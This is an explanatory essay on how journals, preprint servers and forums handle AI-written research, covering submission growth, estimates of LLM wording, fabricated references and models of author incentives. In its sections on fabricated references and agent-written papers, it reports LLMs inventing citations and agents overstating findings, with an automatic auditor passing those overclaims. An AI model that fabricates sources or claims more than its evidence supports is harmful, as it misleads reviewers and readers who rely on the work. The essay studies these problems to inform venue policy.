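# Provenance, vouching and moderation for AI-written research: how journals, preprint servers and forums treat it

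## How research writing reaches readers, and the degrees of AI involvement

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then write or edit prose, code and mathematics on request. They can produce a plausible research paper in minutes. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, can also run the study behind a paper and submit the result. Journals, preprint servers, conferences and online forums therefore have to decide what to ask about how a text was made, whom to hold responsible for it and what to turn away. These venues already differed in how they accepted research and in what their readers could count on.

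### How a text gets in

At a journal, an editor decides whether to publish a paper. Skipper (2021), who edits *Nature*, described its process in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*. A staff editor with research experience reads the paper and rejects it if the evidence looks too weak to support the claims. Otherwise, the editor sends it to two or three outside experts, called referees, or to more if the work crosses disciplines. The authors revise the paper and the referees reread it, typically over several rounds, before the editor accepts or rejects it.

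Referees only advise journals. Under *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a journal need not send a paper out for review, or follow the referees' advice if it does. It can even reject a paper after acceptance if doubts arise about the integrity of the work. Good referees are also hard to find. Before committing to review a paper, editors at the life-science journal eLife consider whether they will be able to find good referees for it.

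Readers of a journal article can assume that a few specialists reviewed it and that an editor vouched for it on the journal's behalf. That falls short of a guarantee, and ICMJE concedes that the value of peer review is "widely debated".

A preprint server posts papers before any of this has happened. The server that matters most here is arXiv, which the physicist Paul Ginsparg built in 1991. It covers physics, mathematics, computer science and several other fields, and Physics Today reported that it held nearly 3 million preprints and received roughly 24,000 a month. Before a paper goes online, volunteer moderators, each with the highest degree in their subject, check whether it fits a field that arXiv serves, has the form and care of scholarly work, and contains original research. They do not referee papers or send authors comments. First-time authors in a subject may also need an endorsement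 from someone who already publishes there.

Ginsparg told Singh (2025), who studies how AI changes scientific work, that a seasoned moderator performs "the one look approximation to peer review", skimming ten to fifteen abstracts a day for signs that an author does not know the field. A paper declaring Einstein wrong fails if its author seems unaware of why physicists find that improbable, but a mistaken paper by someone who knows the literature will usually get through. Ginsparg calls this "career review". Passing it shows that a paper looks like the work of someone in the field, but is almost no evidence that the argument holds.

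Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where referees work to a fixed schedule. At NeurIPS, one of the largest, the handbook (NeurIPS, 2026) limits papers to nine pages of content and keeps both authors and reviewers anonymous. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, recommends the reviewers and makes sure they do their job properly. Authors can respond to the reviews but cannot revise the paper during that period. The reviewers then discuss the paper with the area chair, who settles the decision with a more senior colleague. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and an author must attend to present the work.

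According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions that year, just under a quarter. Authors could not reply when an area chair raised a new objection late in the process because, the chairs explained, this would have added weeks and derailed the planning of the conference. So a NeurIPS paper has gone through one round of expert review, while a *Nature* paper has often gone through several, but readers of the NeurIPS paper can look up the reviewers' criticisms.

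Open forums have no referees. Three are relevant here because much research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, is posted or discussed on them. LessWrong is a site about human rationality that has become a main venue for writing on AI risk. The AI Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical alignment work, and its members can promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. The EA Forum serves the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources.

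LessWrong's moderators read the first submission of every new user. If they reject it, they give a reason and put the text on a public page, a practice that *[New] Rejected Content Section* introduced partly so that nervous newcomers could see how low the standard was. Readers then vote posts up or down, and the votes feed a running score for each author, called karma. New users can post only once a week until they have earned some. On comments, readers of both LessWrong and the EA Forum can vote separately on whether a comment deserves attention and whether they agree with it. A post can get a high score because regular users found it worth their time, even if nobody reran the experiment.

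### Degrees of AI involvement

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often a chatbot changes a correct answer when the user objects. The researcher asks it 500 questions, objects to every correct answer, counts the changes, and writes a paper on the results. AI could be involved in this paper in any of the following ways.

| What the AI does | Whose wording | Whose ideas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | The researcher's | The researcher's |
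| Gives feedback on a draft, and suggests objecting to wrong answers as well | The researcher's | Partly the AI's |
| Translates the finished paper from Portuguese into English | The AI's, sentence by sentence after the original | The researcher's |
| Redrafts a rough version | Mostly the AI's | The researcher's, if the meaning survives |
| Drafts the paper from a one-page outline and the results | The AI's | Mostly the researcher's; the AI fills the gaps |
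| Chooses the question, does the study, writes it up and submits it, as an agent | The AI's | The AI's |

The AI does more further down the table, but its contributions to the wording and to the ideas do not increase together. The feedback adds a second experiment, which could overturn the paper's conclusion. The original count would make a chatbot look too easily swayed even if it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones, which would be sensible reconsideration. Yet an LLM wrote none of the paper's sentences. In the translation, an LLM wrote every English sentence, but the finding did not change.

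Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, argues from such cases that "no single scale can capture the relevant distinctions". Xexéo proposes describing each document or paragraph under separate headings for form, generation and evaluation, and optional ones for intent, control and traceability that add detail.

A single scale of AI use loses information. The University of Rochester's *Guidelines for Transparency of GenAI Use in Research* (2026) sort AI use into four levels, from minimal to high. The lowest level includes both correcting spelling and using an LLM as a partner for ideas, and the "moderate" level includes both refining the argument and drafting whole sections. A researcher who reports moderate use therefore hasn't disclosed whether AI refined the argument or drafted sections. The level also depends on human review, since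 a literature summary counts as moderate if a person reviews it and as high if nobody does.

Lists of tasks avoid the problem if they cover enough. The STM Association, a trade body for academic publishers, distinguishes nine uses in its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), including language correction, drafting and translation. It deliberately leaves out AI use in the research itself, so the Lisbon researcher would find no entry for the suggested experiment. Weaver, McNeice and colleagues (2026) have put a longer list out for consultation in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure*. Its 18 tasks begin with idea generation and hypothesis development, and it lists study design separately from translation.

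*Project Rachel* (2025), a study of whether an AI can become a scholarly author, uses the common distinction between AI-assisted writing, in which people use tools to polish their own ideas and prose, and AI-generated content, which comes mainly from algorithms with minimal human intervention. A paper that an LLM drafts from a detailed outline fits neither description. It is clearer to call a text AI-assisted if most of its wording is a person's and AI-written if most of it is an LLM's, whoever had the ideas.

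The machine-translated paper is AI-written by that definition, so readers can conclude little from the label alone. arXiv has required an English version of every paper since February 2026, and it accepts automated translations if they are faithful to the original, according to the translation-industry outlet Slator.

The border is hardest to find in redrafting. In the discussion beneath *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a 2026 announcement, a moderator placed it somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row. The announcement itself warns that LLM edits often change what a sentence claims by swapping a word or adding a qualifier, and that authors tend to miss this because they skim over typical LLM prose. Help with wording and help with ideas can vary independently, but a heavy redraft may alter the ideas without anyone asking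 for it.

When agents do the work, the last row of the table covers a range of autonomy. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) divides this range into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by how much people intervene. The levels don't measure the quality of the science. At level 1, the system performs one bounded task, such as analysing the chatbot's answers. At level 4, a person names only a broad domain, such as the reliability of chatbots, and the system forms its own questions and hypotheses, runs the experiments and writes up the conclusions. At level 5, the system also identifies which problems are important, and people don't intervene in the process of discovery at all.

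Practice often doesn't fit neatly into degrees of AI involvement. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematics and machine learning, describes an agent that runs one experiment after another without waiting for approval. It changes one variable each time and records the outcome in a report. The researcher reads the report now and then and changes the plan, so a person still directs the work even at the guide's highest level. The known weaknesses are that the agent may spend too long on an unproductive direction and that its ideas may not be new.

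*AutoResearch AI* (2026) grades systems partly by who has the authority to check and accept the results. It puts The AI Scientist, a pipeline that goes from idea to finished paper, at only L2 on a scale from L0 to L4. The software may do nearly all the work, but people still decide whether to accept the result.

### Three questions about one text

Arguments about AI-written research often mix up three questions. The first is provenance, meaning who or what wrote the text, with which tools and with what checking. The second is vouching. A person who vouches for a text takes responsibility for it, can be questioned about it, and loses standing if it is bad. The third is moderation, the venue's decision, short of full peer review, to admit a text, label it, make it less visible or remove it.

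Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For about three months from November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, turned away most papers about AI. Its director, Cohen (2026), explained that this was to ease the pressure on its moderators. The rule was based on topic, so it covered a professor's theory of the future of AI even if the professor wrote it without AI help, but not an LLM-written paper on housing.

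A name on a paper also doesn't show that anyone vouches for it. arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, but only when all of them have consented, CERN Courier reported. A fabricated paper may list scientists as authors without their knowledge.

The hardest case for a venue deciding what to accept is a correct paper that nobody will sign. Suppose a hobbyist leaves an AI agent running overnight and it solves a small open problem in mathematics. The hobbyist has kept every log, so the provenance is clear. But the hobbyist can't follow the proof and won't sign the paper, and neither will the two mathematicians who receive it by email.

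NeurIPS would not accept this paper, because it would have no author. Authors there may use any tool to prepare a paper, but they are responsible for its entire content, so agents and LLMs cannot be authors. arXiv's rules lead to the same result. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* also calls for a human collaborator who puts real thought into the text and vouches for it, but it lets an agent submit alone if the agent has information that is not widely known and a thought-through belief that publishing it will substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. A small theorem would hardly qualify, but at least one venue is willing to accept a text that no person answers for if its content is important enough.

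The best reason for refusing the proof is that the venue does not know it is correct. The example stipulates that it is, but a moderator sees only a PDF, and someone's willingness to sign it is the usual evidence that somebody has read it closely. This reason is much weaker if the proof has passed a proof checker, a program that verifies every step. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement the program checked means the same as the theorem in the abstract, and nobody has yet offered to do this.

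## How much AI-written research is submitted, and how good it is

arXiv received 9,869 papers in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, published these counts when arXiv tightened its limit on how often an author may submit. Submissions doubled in eight years and then doubled again in two.

The earlier growth works out at a little under 10% a year. If it had continued, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, roughly 15,700 fewer than it did. The new limit hasn't reduced submissions so far. In October, the first month of the limit, arXiv received a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

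These figures count submissions before moderators reject any, so they measure the moderators' workload better than the growth of the literature. September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

### How much of the growth AI explains

Researchers who write with an LLM may finish more papers, but AI is also a popular new subject that attracts papers people write unaided. These two effects are hard to separate in cs.AI, arXiv's category for artificial intelligence. Submissions there grew more than sixfold in two years, according to Avasthi (2026), a critic of the new limit. Gault (2026), reporting for the news site 404 Media, gives the sixfold figure for all of computer science, which can't be right. Given arXiv's overall growth, computer science would have had to make up less than a fifth of submissions in 2024, even if no other field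 had grown, and its share was much larger.

Boboris claims only that AI tools are "helping drive" the increase. Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied the question using more than 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, SocArXiv and the biology and medicine servers bioRxiv and medRxiv. They used interrupted time-series models, which project the trend from before an event and treat any later break in it as the event's effect. These models can't distinguish the arrival of LLMs from anything else that changed around the same time. The data also stop in 2025, so they miss the most recent growth.

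Boboris reports that repositories in general are seeing a sharp rise in submissions per author. This suggests that AI is increasing submissions as a tool rather than as a fashionable topic, which would mostly bring in new authors. People disagree about what the extra papers are worth. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up much of the moderators' time. arXiv complains of thin papers, dense AI-written papers and "salami" papers, which split one study into several articles. Prolific authors told Times Higher Education that their output has good explanations. Avasthi argues that someone whose agents run analyses overnight can now get from a question to a result in days, and that this is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the results.

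The 15,700 extra papers are a reasonable first guess at how many AI added in September, both as a tool for producing papers and as a topic for them. We can't tell from the totals how many of these papers are separate studies and how many are parts of a single study split into several papers.

### LLM wording in papers

Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, words that LLMs favour have become much more common in scientific papers. They include showy words like *delve* and *underscore* and ordinary ones like *these*. Researchers can use this increase to estimate how many papers were written or edited with an LLM, without judging any single paper.

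Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, applied this idea to about 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers. They fitted a straight line to the monthly share of abstracts containing the word *these* from 2018 to 2022, then extended it. The line reaches 33% in December 2025, when the actual share was 50%. So without LLMs, 67 of every 100 abstracts would have lacked the word, and LLMs apparently added it to 17 of those 67. That implies an LLM worked on at least a quarter of the abstracts, since it may have worked on others without adding *these*.

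Let *p* be the share of papers that would contain a marker word if nobody used LLMs, *r* the share of LLM-edited papers that contain it, and *q* the share of all papers that contain it. Then the share of LLM-edited papers is (*q* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*). Nobody can observe *r* directly, but it can't exceed 1, so setting it to 1 gives a lower bound. Holzwarth and colleagues tighten the bound by counting papers that contain any word from a large set. Nearly every LLM-edited paper will contain at least one of these words, so *r* is close to 1 and the bound can serve as an estimate.

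Holzwarth and colleagues estimate the share at 19% of papers in 2023, 52% in 2024, 77% in 2025 and 89% in December 2025. In simulated data the method recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but a simulation can't confirm that the straight line still held in 2025. An error in the line changes the estimate a lot when most papers would contain a marker word anyway. For example, if the line predicts 80% and the observed share is 97.8%, the estimate is 89%. If people had picked up LLM phrases from their reading and the correct prediction was 90%, the estimate would fall to 78%. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that other writers now avoid the telltale words, but they think both effects are small compared with direct LLM editing.

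Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, estimate that share at 54% for 2025, with a statistical error of 8 percentage points either way. They counted 38 marker words in 207,111 astronomy papers, relative to each paper's length, and fitted a mixture model, which treats the papers as a blend of two groups with different typical rates. They calibrated the rate for unaided writing on papers from before 2020, and the rate for aided writing on 392 papers whose authors disclose LLM use, after removing false matches such as the Gemini telescopes and colleagues named Claude. Other assumptions about how unaided writing would have changed since 2020 raise the estimate to about 80%, and none of their tests lowered it below 36%.

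Saad and Ting also found that the excess of marker words in LLM-aided papers more than halved between 2023 and 2026 as authors adapted. A method that assumes a constant excess would wrongly show this as a fall in LLM use.

Another kind of mixture model uses text that researchers prompted an LLM to write. Using word frequencies, Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that LLMs had modified up to 22% of computer-science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024. Results from prompted text depend heavily on the model and the prompt. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies of the same computer-science abstracts from early 2024 that estimated 35% and 18%.

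The change also appears in Korean. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) applies Holzwarth and colleagues' estimator to Korean-language abstracts and finds a steep rise between 2025 and 2026. The English abstracts of the same articles began to shift about a year earlier.

| Papers | Period | Estimated share with LLM wording | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer science | By September 2024 | Up to 22% | Liang and colleagues |
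| Biomedicine, abstracts | 2025 | 53% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Biomedicine, full text | 2025 | 77% | Holzwarth and colleagues |
| Astronomy, full text | 2025 | 54% (36% to about 80%) | Saad and Ting |
| Korean journals, abstracts | 2025 | 42% | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* |
| Korean journals, abstracts | 2026 | 72% | *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* |

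One paragraph polished by an LLM can be enough for a paper to count, so none of these figures is an estimate of how many papers are AI-written. Full papers score higher than abstracts partly because a longer text has more places where traces of LLM use can appear.

Much of the use is probably for help with language. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate 2025 use at 72% in countries where most people aren't native English speakers and 37% where most are. In passages of equal length, they found LLM wording about twice as often in Discussion sections (68%) as in Methods sections (32%). Almost all the astronomers who disclosed LLM use said they used it for grammar, clarity or editing, but only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any, and people who disclose may well be the lighter users. In the Korean study's tests, however, light polishing alone could not produce the vocabulary that Korean abstracts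 now contain, though these tests used only one model and one prompt.

### Output per author and the value of polished prose

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tracked individual authors rather than total output. The team, which included arXiv's founder, Ginsparg, used 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, a repository for social science and law. To learn what LLM wording looks like, they had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that resembled the rewrites closely enough, then compared the author's output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had not adopted LLMs.

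LLM adoption was associated with an increase in output of 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. These figures exclude core AI fields, so that the boom in AI research would not inflate them. The increase was largest, between 43.0% and 89.3%, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it was between 23.7% and 46.2%. One would expect this difference if LLMs mainly save people the work of writing in a second language, so it makes it more plausible that LLMs caused the increase.

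Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation, however, and their way of dating adoption has a weakness. An author counts as an adopter only after submitting an abstract that triggers the detector, and someone entering a productive spell submits more abstracts that might trigger it. Some of the rise in output could therefore lead to the "adoption" rather than follow from it. Different detection methods and thresholds changed the size of the effect but left it positive.

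The effect is also too small to explain arXiv's recent growth. Even if every author had adopted LLMs after September 2024 and gained 36%, submissions would have risen by only about a third, and many authors had adopted them earlier, which makes the expected increase smaller. Part of the difference is probably because the tools of 2026 are far more capable than those in the study. New authors and the popularity of AI as a subject could account for more of it.

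Kusumegi and colleagues also tested whether complex writing still goes with good research. They measured complexity by sentence and word length. As a proxy for quality, they checked whether a preprint from 2023 or later had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to have done so if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. Referees' scores for the 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

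This result compares plain and elaborate LLM-assisted papers, so it doesn't show whether LLM-assisted papers are worse on average. Referees may also have recognised LLM prose and marked it down because they disliked the style. Even so, editors now have much less reason to take sophisticated prose as a sign of a careful author.

More recent evidence on quality comes from ICLR, whose 2027 policy singles out "no-reviewer" submissions, those with no author on the programme committee. Last year the conference rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the committee. The organisers write that many of these submissions clearly involve low-quality or AI-generated content, but that many were excellent. Newcomers' papers probably did worse before LLMs too, in which case AI doesn't explain the whole gap.

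### Fabricated references

A fabricated reference is better evidence of unchecked LLM output than any style of prose, because anyone can check whether the cited work exists. The Next Web reported that arXiv now bans authors for a year on grounds that include fabricated references.

The largest count comes from Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who audited almost 2.5 million biomedical papers that appeared between January 2023 and February 2026. They published it as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. In 2023, 1 in 2,828 papers had at least one fabricated reference, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

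According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the audit used software to look up the identifier attached to each reference and compare the record with the title in the citing paper. Where they differed, the software searched four databases, including Google Scholar, and counted the reference as fabricated if it found nothing, or as having the wrong identifier if it found the work. The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, most of which had only one or two. In the worst example, a 2025 paper on a urological operation, 60% of the 30 references checked were invented. Each invented reference fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

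The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025, which seems to be the twelvefold increase that news reports often mention. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold between 2023 and early 2026.

The audit probably missed many fabricated references. It covered only references with a PubMed identifier, a number from the main index of biomedical papers, which excluded 23% of references according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Fabrications are probably more common among the excluded references, because an invented paper has no identifier. When the researchers checked flagged references, 91% were fabricated, but, as Practical Neurology noted, they did not check how many fabrications the software missed.

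They also could not establish the cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, also invent references, and some of the affected papers fit that pattern. The timing suggests LLMs, since the steep rise began in 2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT would have started to pass review. The two explanations overlap, because paper mills can use LLMs.

These rates are far lower than the estimates of LLM use. If 89% of biomedical papers had LLM wording by the end of 2025 and 1 in 277 had a detected fabricated reference soon after, about 1 in 250 LLM-touched papers had one. Because the audit undercounts, the true share could be considerably higher, but it would still be far below the rate of LLM use. Most researchers who use LLMs evidently check their references or get them from somewhere else. LLMs do far worse on their own. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations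 in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 13 LLMs got between 14% and 95% of citations wrong, counting corrupted details of real papers as well as invented papers.

AI researchers also submit papers with fabricated citations, even though they know this weakness of LLMs well. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 fabricated citations in 53 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025, about 1%. Each paper had got past several expert reviewers. The same work reports more than 50 fabrications in submissions to ICLR 2026, some in papers that reviewers had rated 8 out of 10. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) finds fabricated references in about 300 of 17,842 papers, or 1.7%, from the main language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025.

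*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 fabricated references in the 2025 proceedings of the main US conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings. Across all the venues in the study, software flagged 464 suspicious references, and people confirmed only 30 as fabricated after conservative checks. One fabricated reference credited four prominent scholars in the field with a paper they never wrote, and they wrote nothing else together that year.

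These rates shouldn't be used to rank fields, because each study used its own databases and standard of proof. Counts that rely on manual confirmation also tend to be too low. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) instead measures the rate of citations that match no known title, in more than 2 million preprints and a large set of journal articles. It then subtracts the rate from before LLMs, when typing errors and obscure reports already left some citations unmatched. This method doesn't require proof that any particular reference is fake, but it assumes that the rate of unmatched citations from other causes has stayed the same.

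### Papers written by agents

When an agent does the whole study, a reader needs to check much more than whether the references exist. *SCIENTIST CREW* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) describes a system of 30 specialised agents that turns a folder of code and results into a finished paper. Every reference comes from a bibliographic database, so the system can't invent one. A short program recomputes every number from the raw results. In the researchers' own runs, these and other checks stopped 85 errors, from dead citation keys to tables that were too wide for their column.

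Two people then audited five finished papers by hand. The system had written two, and a single Claude Code agent, a commercial coding tool, had written the other three. The numbers were almost always right in both groups. The remaining errors were claims broader than the evidence supported. In the chatbot study from the previous section, an equivalent error would be testing one chatbot on 500 questions and concluding that "chatbots abandon correct answers under pressure". Nguyen and Bagci's automatic auditor had approved such sentences because the data supported a narrower version of them. Nguyen and Bagci changed the system to also list what a study had not tested, and the auditor then caught four of five overreaching sentences instead of three.

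Five papers are too few to estimate an error rate, and the system's developers evaluated it themselves. The tasks were also favourable, since the agents received clean results from finished experiments and at least one study was deliberately small enough to check by hand. An agent that also designs the experiment can make many more kinds of mistakes.

Nguyen and Bagci cite a separate audit of agent-written papers, which found that most of the unsupported numbers it identified were real values from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Suppose the chatbot paper reports that 31% of correct answers changed, but the 31% comes from a pilot with a different chatbot. A checker who searches the results for "31%" will find it and move on. To catch the error, someone has to know which run the sentence describes. A test that looks only for invented numbers would therefore miss most of the unsupported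 numbers in that audit.

Human authors also misreport numbers and overstate their findings. The five-paper study didn't audit human papers for comparison, so it can't show whether agents are worse. The number of agent-written submissions is also unknown, because arXiv's totals and the studies of marker words don't separate papers written by agents from papers that a person wrote with AI help.

### How much good work AI has added

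Failure is much easier to measure than good work. Readers can spot a fabricated reference the day a paper appears, but the value of a result may take years to become clear. Counting papers doesn't help, because a researcher who splits one study into three looks three times as productive. Peer review is a better guide, but conferences have a limited number of places, so acceptances could stay level even if submissions were improving.

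Kusumegi and colleagues found that after adopting LLMs, authors cited slightly newer works, were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and did not shift towards already famous papers. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that LLMs help people find literature they would otherwise have missed, though citing a book is weak evidence of having learned something from it.

To measure how much valuable research AI has added to arXiv, experts would need to rate random samples of papers from before and after LLMs became common, without knowing which period each paper came from. The study would also need reliable records of who used AI and for what, but under 1% of astronomy papers disclose any use. Researchers would then have to estimate which of the good papers would have appeared without AI, perhaps a year later. Until such a study exists, the evidence is compatible with AI having added either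 a great deal of valuable research or mostly filler.

Correctness alone doesn't make a paper good either. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier to expect "a lot of papers that are correct but that nobody cares about". Sigurðsson added that in theoretical work, being interesting may matter more than being correct, since many breakthrough papers had flaws that others later fixed. A correct paper that interests nobody would pass every test described above, including checks that its references exist and its numbers can be reproduced, but a moderator would still have to spend time on it.

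## Why cheap writing weakens the usual filters

Editors and moderators can't check everything, so they judge papers partly by how they look. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that this used to work because writing was expensive. The cost acted as a rough filter on unreliable work, and AI has weakened the filter without making papers much cheaper to check. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

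1. A paper that looked competent took a long time to write, and the author needed training to know what such a paper looks like.
2. Authors with weak results had a small chance of acceptance, so most of them didn't think it worth the time.
3. Papers that looked competent were therefore better than average, and editors could treat appearance as evidence about the rest.
4. LLMs make the same appearance cheap for everyone, while the time needed to check a paper has fallen much less.

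A story that Ginsparg told Singh illustrates how little training an author now needs. Ginsparg's son asked how people outside research would know about arXiv, then gave a chatbot a few prompts about publicising a new theory of the universe. The chatbot produced an abstract, a complete paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting to arXiv. arXiv's rejection rate has risen since 2023, which could be because more such papers are arriving or because moderators have become stricter.

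### The author's decision

An author submits when *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance of acceptance, *V* is the number of hours of work an acceptance is worth to the author, and *c* is the number of hours the paper takes to write. If *V* = 100, a weak author with *p* = 0.1 expects a gain worth 10 hours, and so submits if the paper takes 2 hours to write but not if it takes 40. A strong author with *p* = 0.5 expects a gain worth 50 hours and submits in both cases.

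Suppose 100 strong authors and 300 weak ones are each deciding whether to submit a paper to a journal. If writing it takes 40 hours, only the strong authors submit, and the journal receives 100 papers. If writing it takes 2 hours, they all submit, and the journal receives 400 papers that look much alike, three quarters of which are weak.

The weak author's chance of acceptance can also rise if referees read less carefully. *AI and Publication Commons* models how easier writing increases submissions, overloading reviewers and making their judgments less accurate. Jessica (2026), in *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, calls the result a "review death spiral", since less accurate reviewing gives people more reason to submit sloppy papers.

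The spiral has a limit if the journal has a fixed number of places. The economist Joshua Gans summarises an argument by Scott Cunningham that academics with better tools will write more papers but won't publish more, because journal space and referees' time are fixed. In the extreme case, referees can't tell papers apart and acceptance is a lottery for, say, 50 places. Authors keep submitting until the chance of a place is worth only the time it takes to write a paper. If a place is worth 100 hours of work, that happens at 125 submissions when a paper takes 40 hours and at 2,500 when it takes 2. Authors spend 5,000 hours either way, but referees have twenty times as many papers to read in the second case.

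There is some evidence from economics that barriers to entry matter. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that the number of economics papers on arXiv grew by about 32% in the year to June 2026, while the National Bureau of Economic Research's working-paper series stayed roughly flat. That series is open only to affiliated economists, who had access to the same AI tools. But the two groups are quite different, and neither series measures journal submissions.

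### Who else the cost kept out

How hard a paper was to write also depended on the author's English and free time. Suppose a strong author with a heavy teaching load needs 60 hours to write a paper in a third language. The expected gain is worth only 50 hours of work, so this author does not submit either, until an LLM cuts the writing time to 5 hours. ProMarket's *GenAI Is Already Boosting Scientific Output We Should Embrace It* (2026) covers researchers in economics, sociology and psychology from 2021 to 2024, and lists those outside English-speaking countries among the groups whose output gained most from AI. Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar pattern among preprint authors.

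If 50 such authors join the 400 above, the journal receives 150 strong papers instead of 100, but they make up only a third of submissions. Science may be better off even though the editor's job has become much harder. Nobody knows how many of each kind of author the effort of writing used to keep out, so the real proportions could be much better or worse.

Reducing the work that research takes could also improve what people submit. Deryugina points out in *Will Generative AI Eliminate Academic Journals* that researchers used to continue with marginal projects because they had already put so much work into them. If an early test takes little time, they can drop a weak idea sooner. This helps with authors who want to know whether their idea is any good, but not with those who will gladly spend two hours on a paper for a 10% chance of success.

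The second premise also assumes that weak authors know their chances of acceptance, which they probably don't. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, cites a survey at a large computer-science conference in which the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, when the actual rate was about 25%. If our weak author is overconfident by the same factor and believes *p* is 0.28, 40 hours of work is still enough to deter them, but a milder deterrent might not be.

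Editors never relied on appearance alone. Lawford reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of manuscripts with a lot of AI-generated text, and that its editors were much more likely to reject those manuscripts without review. So the editors could still recognise many of the weak papers, but only after spending time on each one.

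### What fees, quotas and penalties change

A venue can try to replace the lost deterrent with a penalty. If an author suffers a penalty *L* with probability *q*, the condition for submitting becomes *pV* − *qL* > *c*. With *q* = 0.05 and *L* = 200 hours, the expected penalty is 10 hours. This cancels the weak author's expected gain, so the author again does not submit, even though writing takes only 2 hours.

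| Measure | Weak author (*p* = 0.1, *c* = 2) | Strong author (*p* = 0.5, *c* = 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Gains 8 hours per paper and submits | Gains 48 and submits |
| Submission fee worth 10 hours | Would lose 2 and stays out | Gains 38 and submits |
| Quota of two papers, with ten ready | Submits two and gains 16 instead of 80 | Submits two and gains 96 instead of 480 |
| Penalty of 200 hours, with *q* = 0.05 for weak papers and 0.005 for strong ones | Would lose 2 and stays out | Gains 47 and submits |

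Unlike a fee, a penalty can fall mainly on bad papers, but it loses this advantage if careful authors are just as likely to suffer it. It only works if somebody finds the bad papers and the author has something to lose. This penalty would also fail to deter the overconfident author who believes *p* is 0.28, for whom *L* would have to exceed 520 hours.

The timing of a fee matters as much as its size. In the example, a fee paid on submission deters the weak author once it is worth more than 8 hours of work. A fee paid only on acceptance would have to be worth more than 80 hours, because the author expects to pay it only one time in ten. Open-access charges are paid on acceptance, so they do little to discourage speculative submissions. Fourie's census of 500 economics journals found that 113 charge for submission, including 34 of the top 50 but only one of the bottom 50. The median fee is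 $143. For someone who values an hour at $50, that is less than three hours' work, which is too little to deter the weak author.

Fourie also warns that a fee may send a paper to another journal. If half of rejected authors try again, at up to five journals, each paper generates 1.94 submissions on average. If all of them keep trying until a journal accepts the paper, it can generate as many as five. A fee at one journal reduces the profession's total refereeing only if some authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that ask for fewer reports. A long wait for a decision also deters authors, so a slow journal can charge a lower fee.

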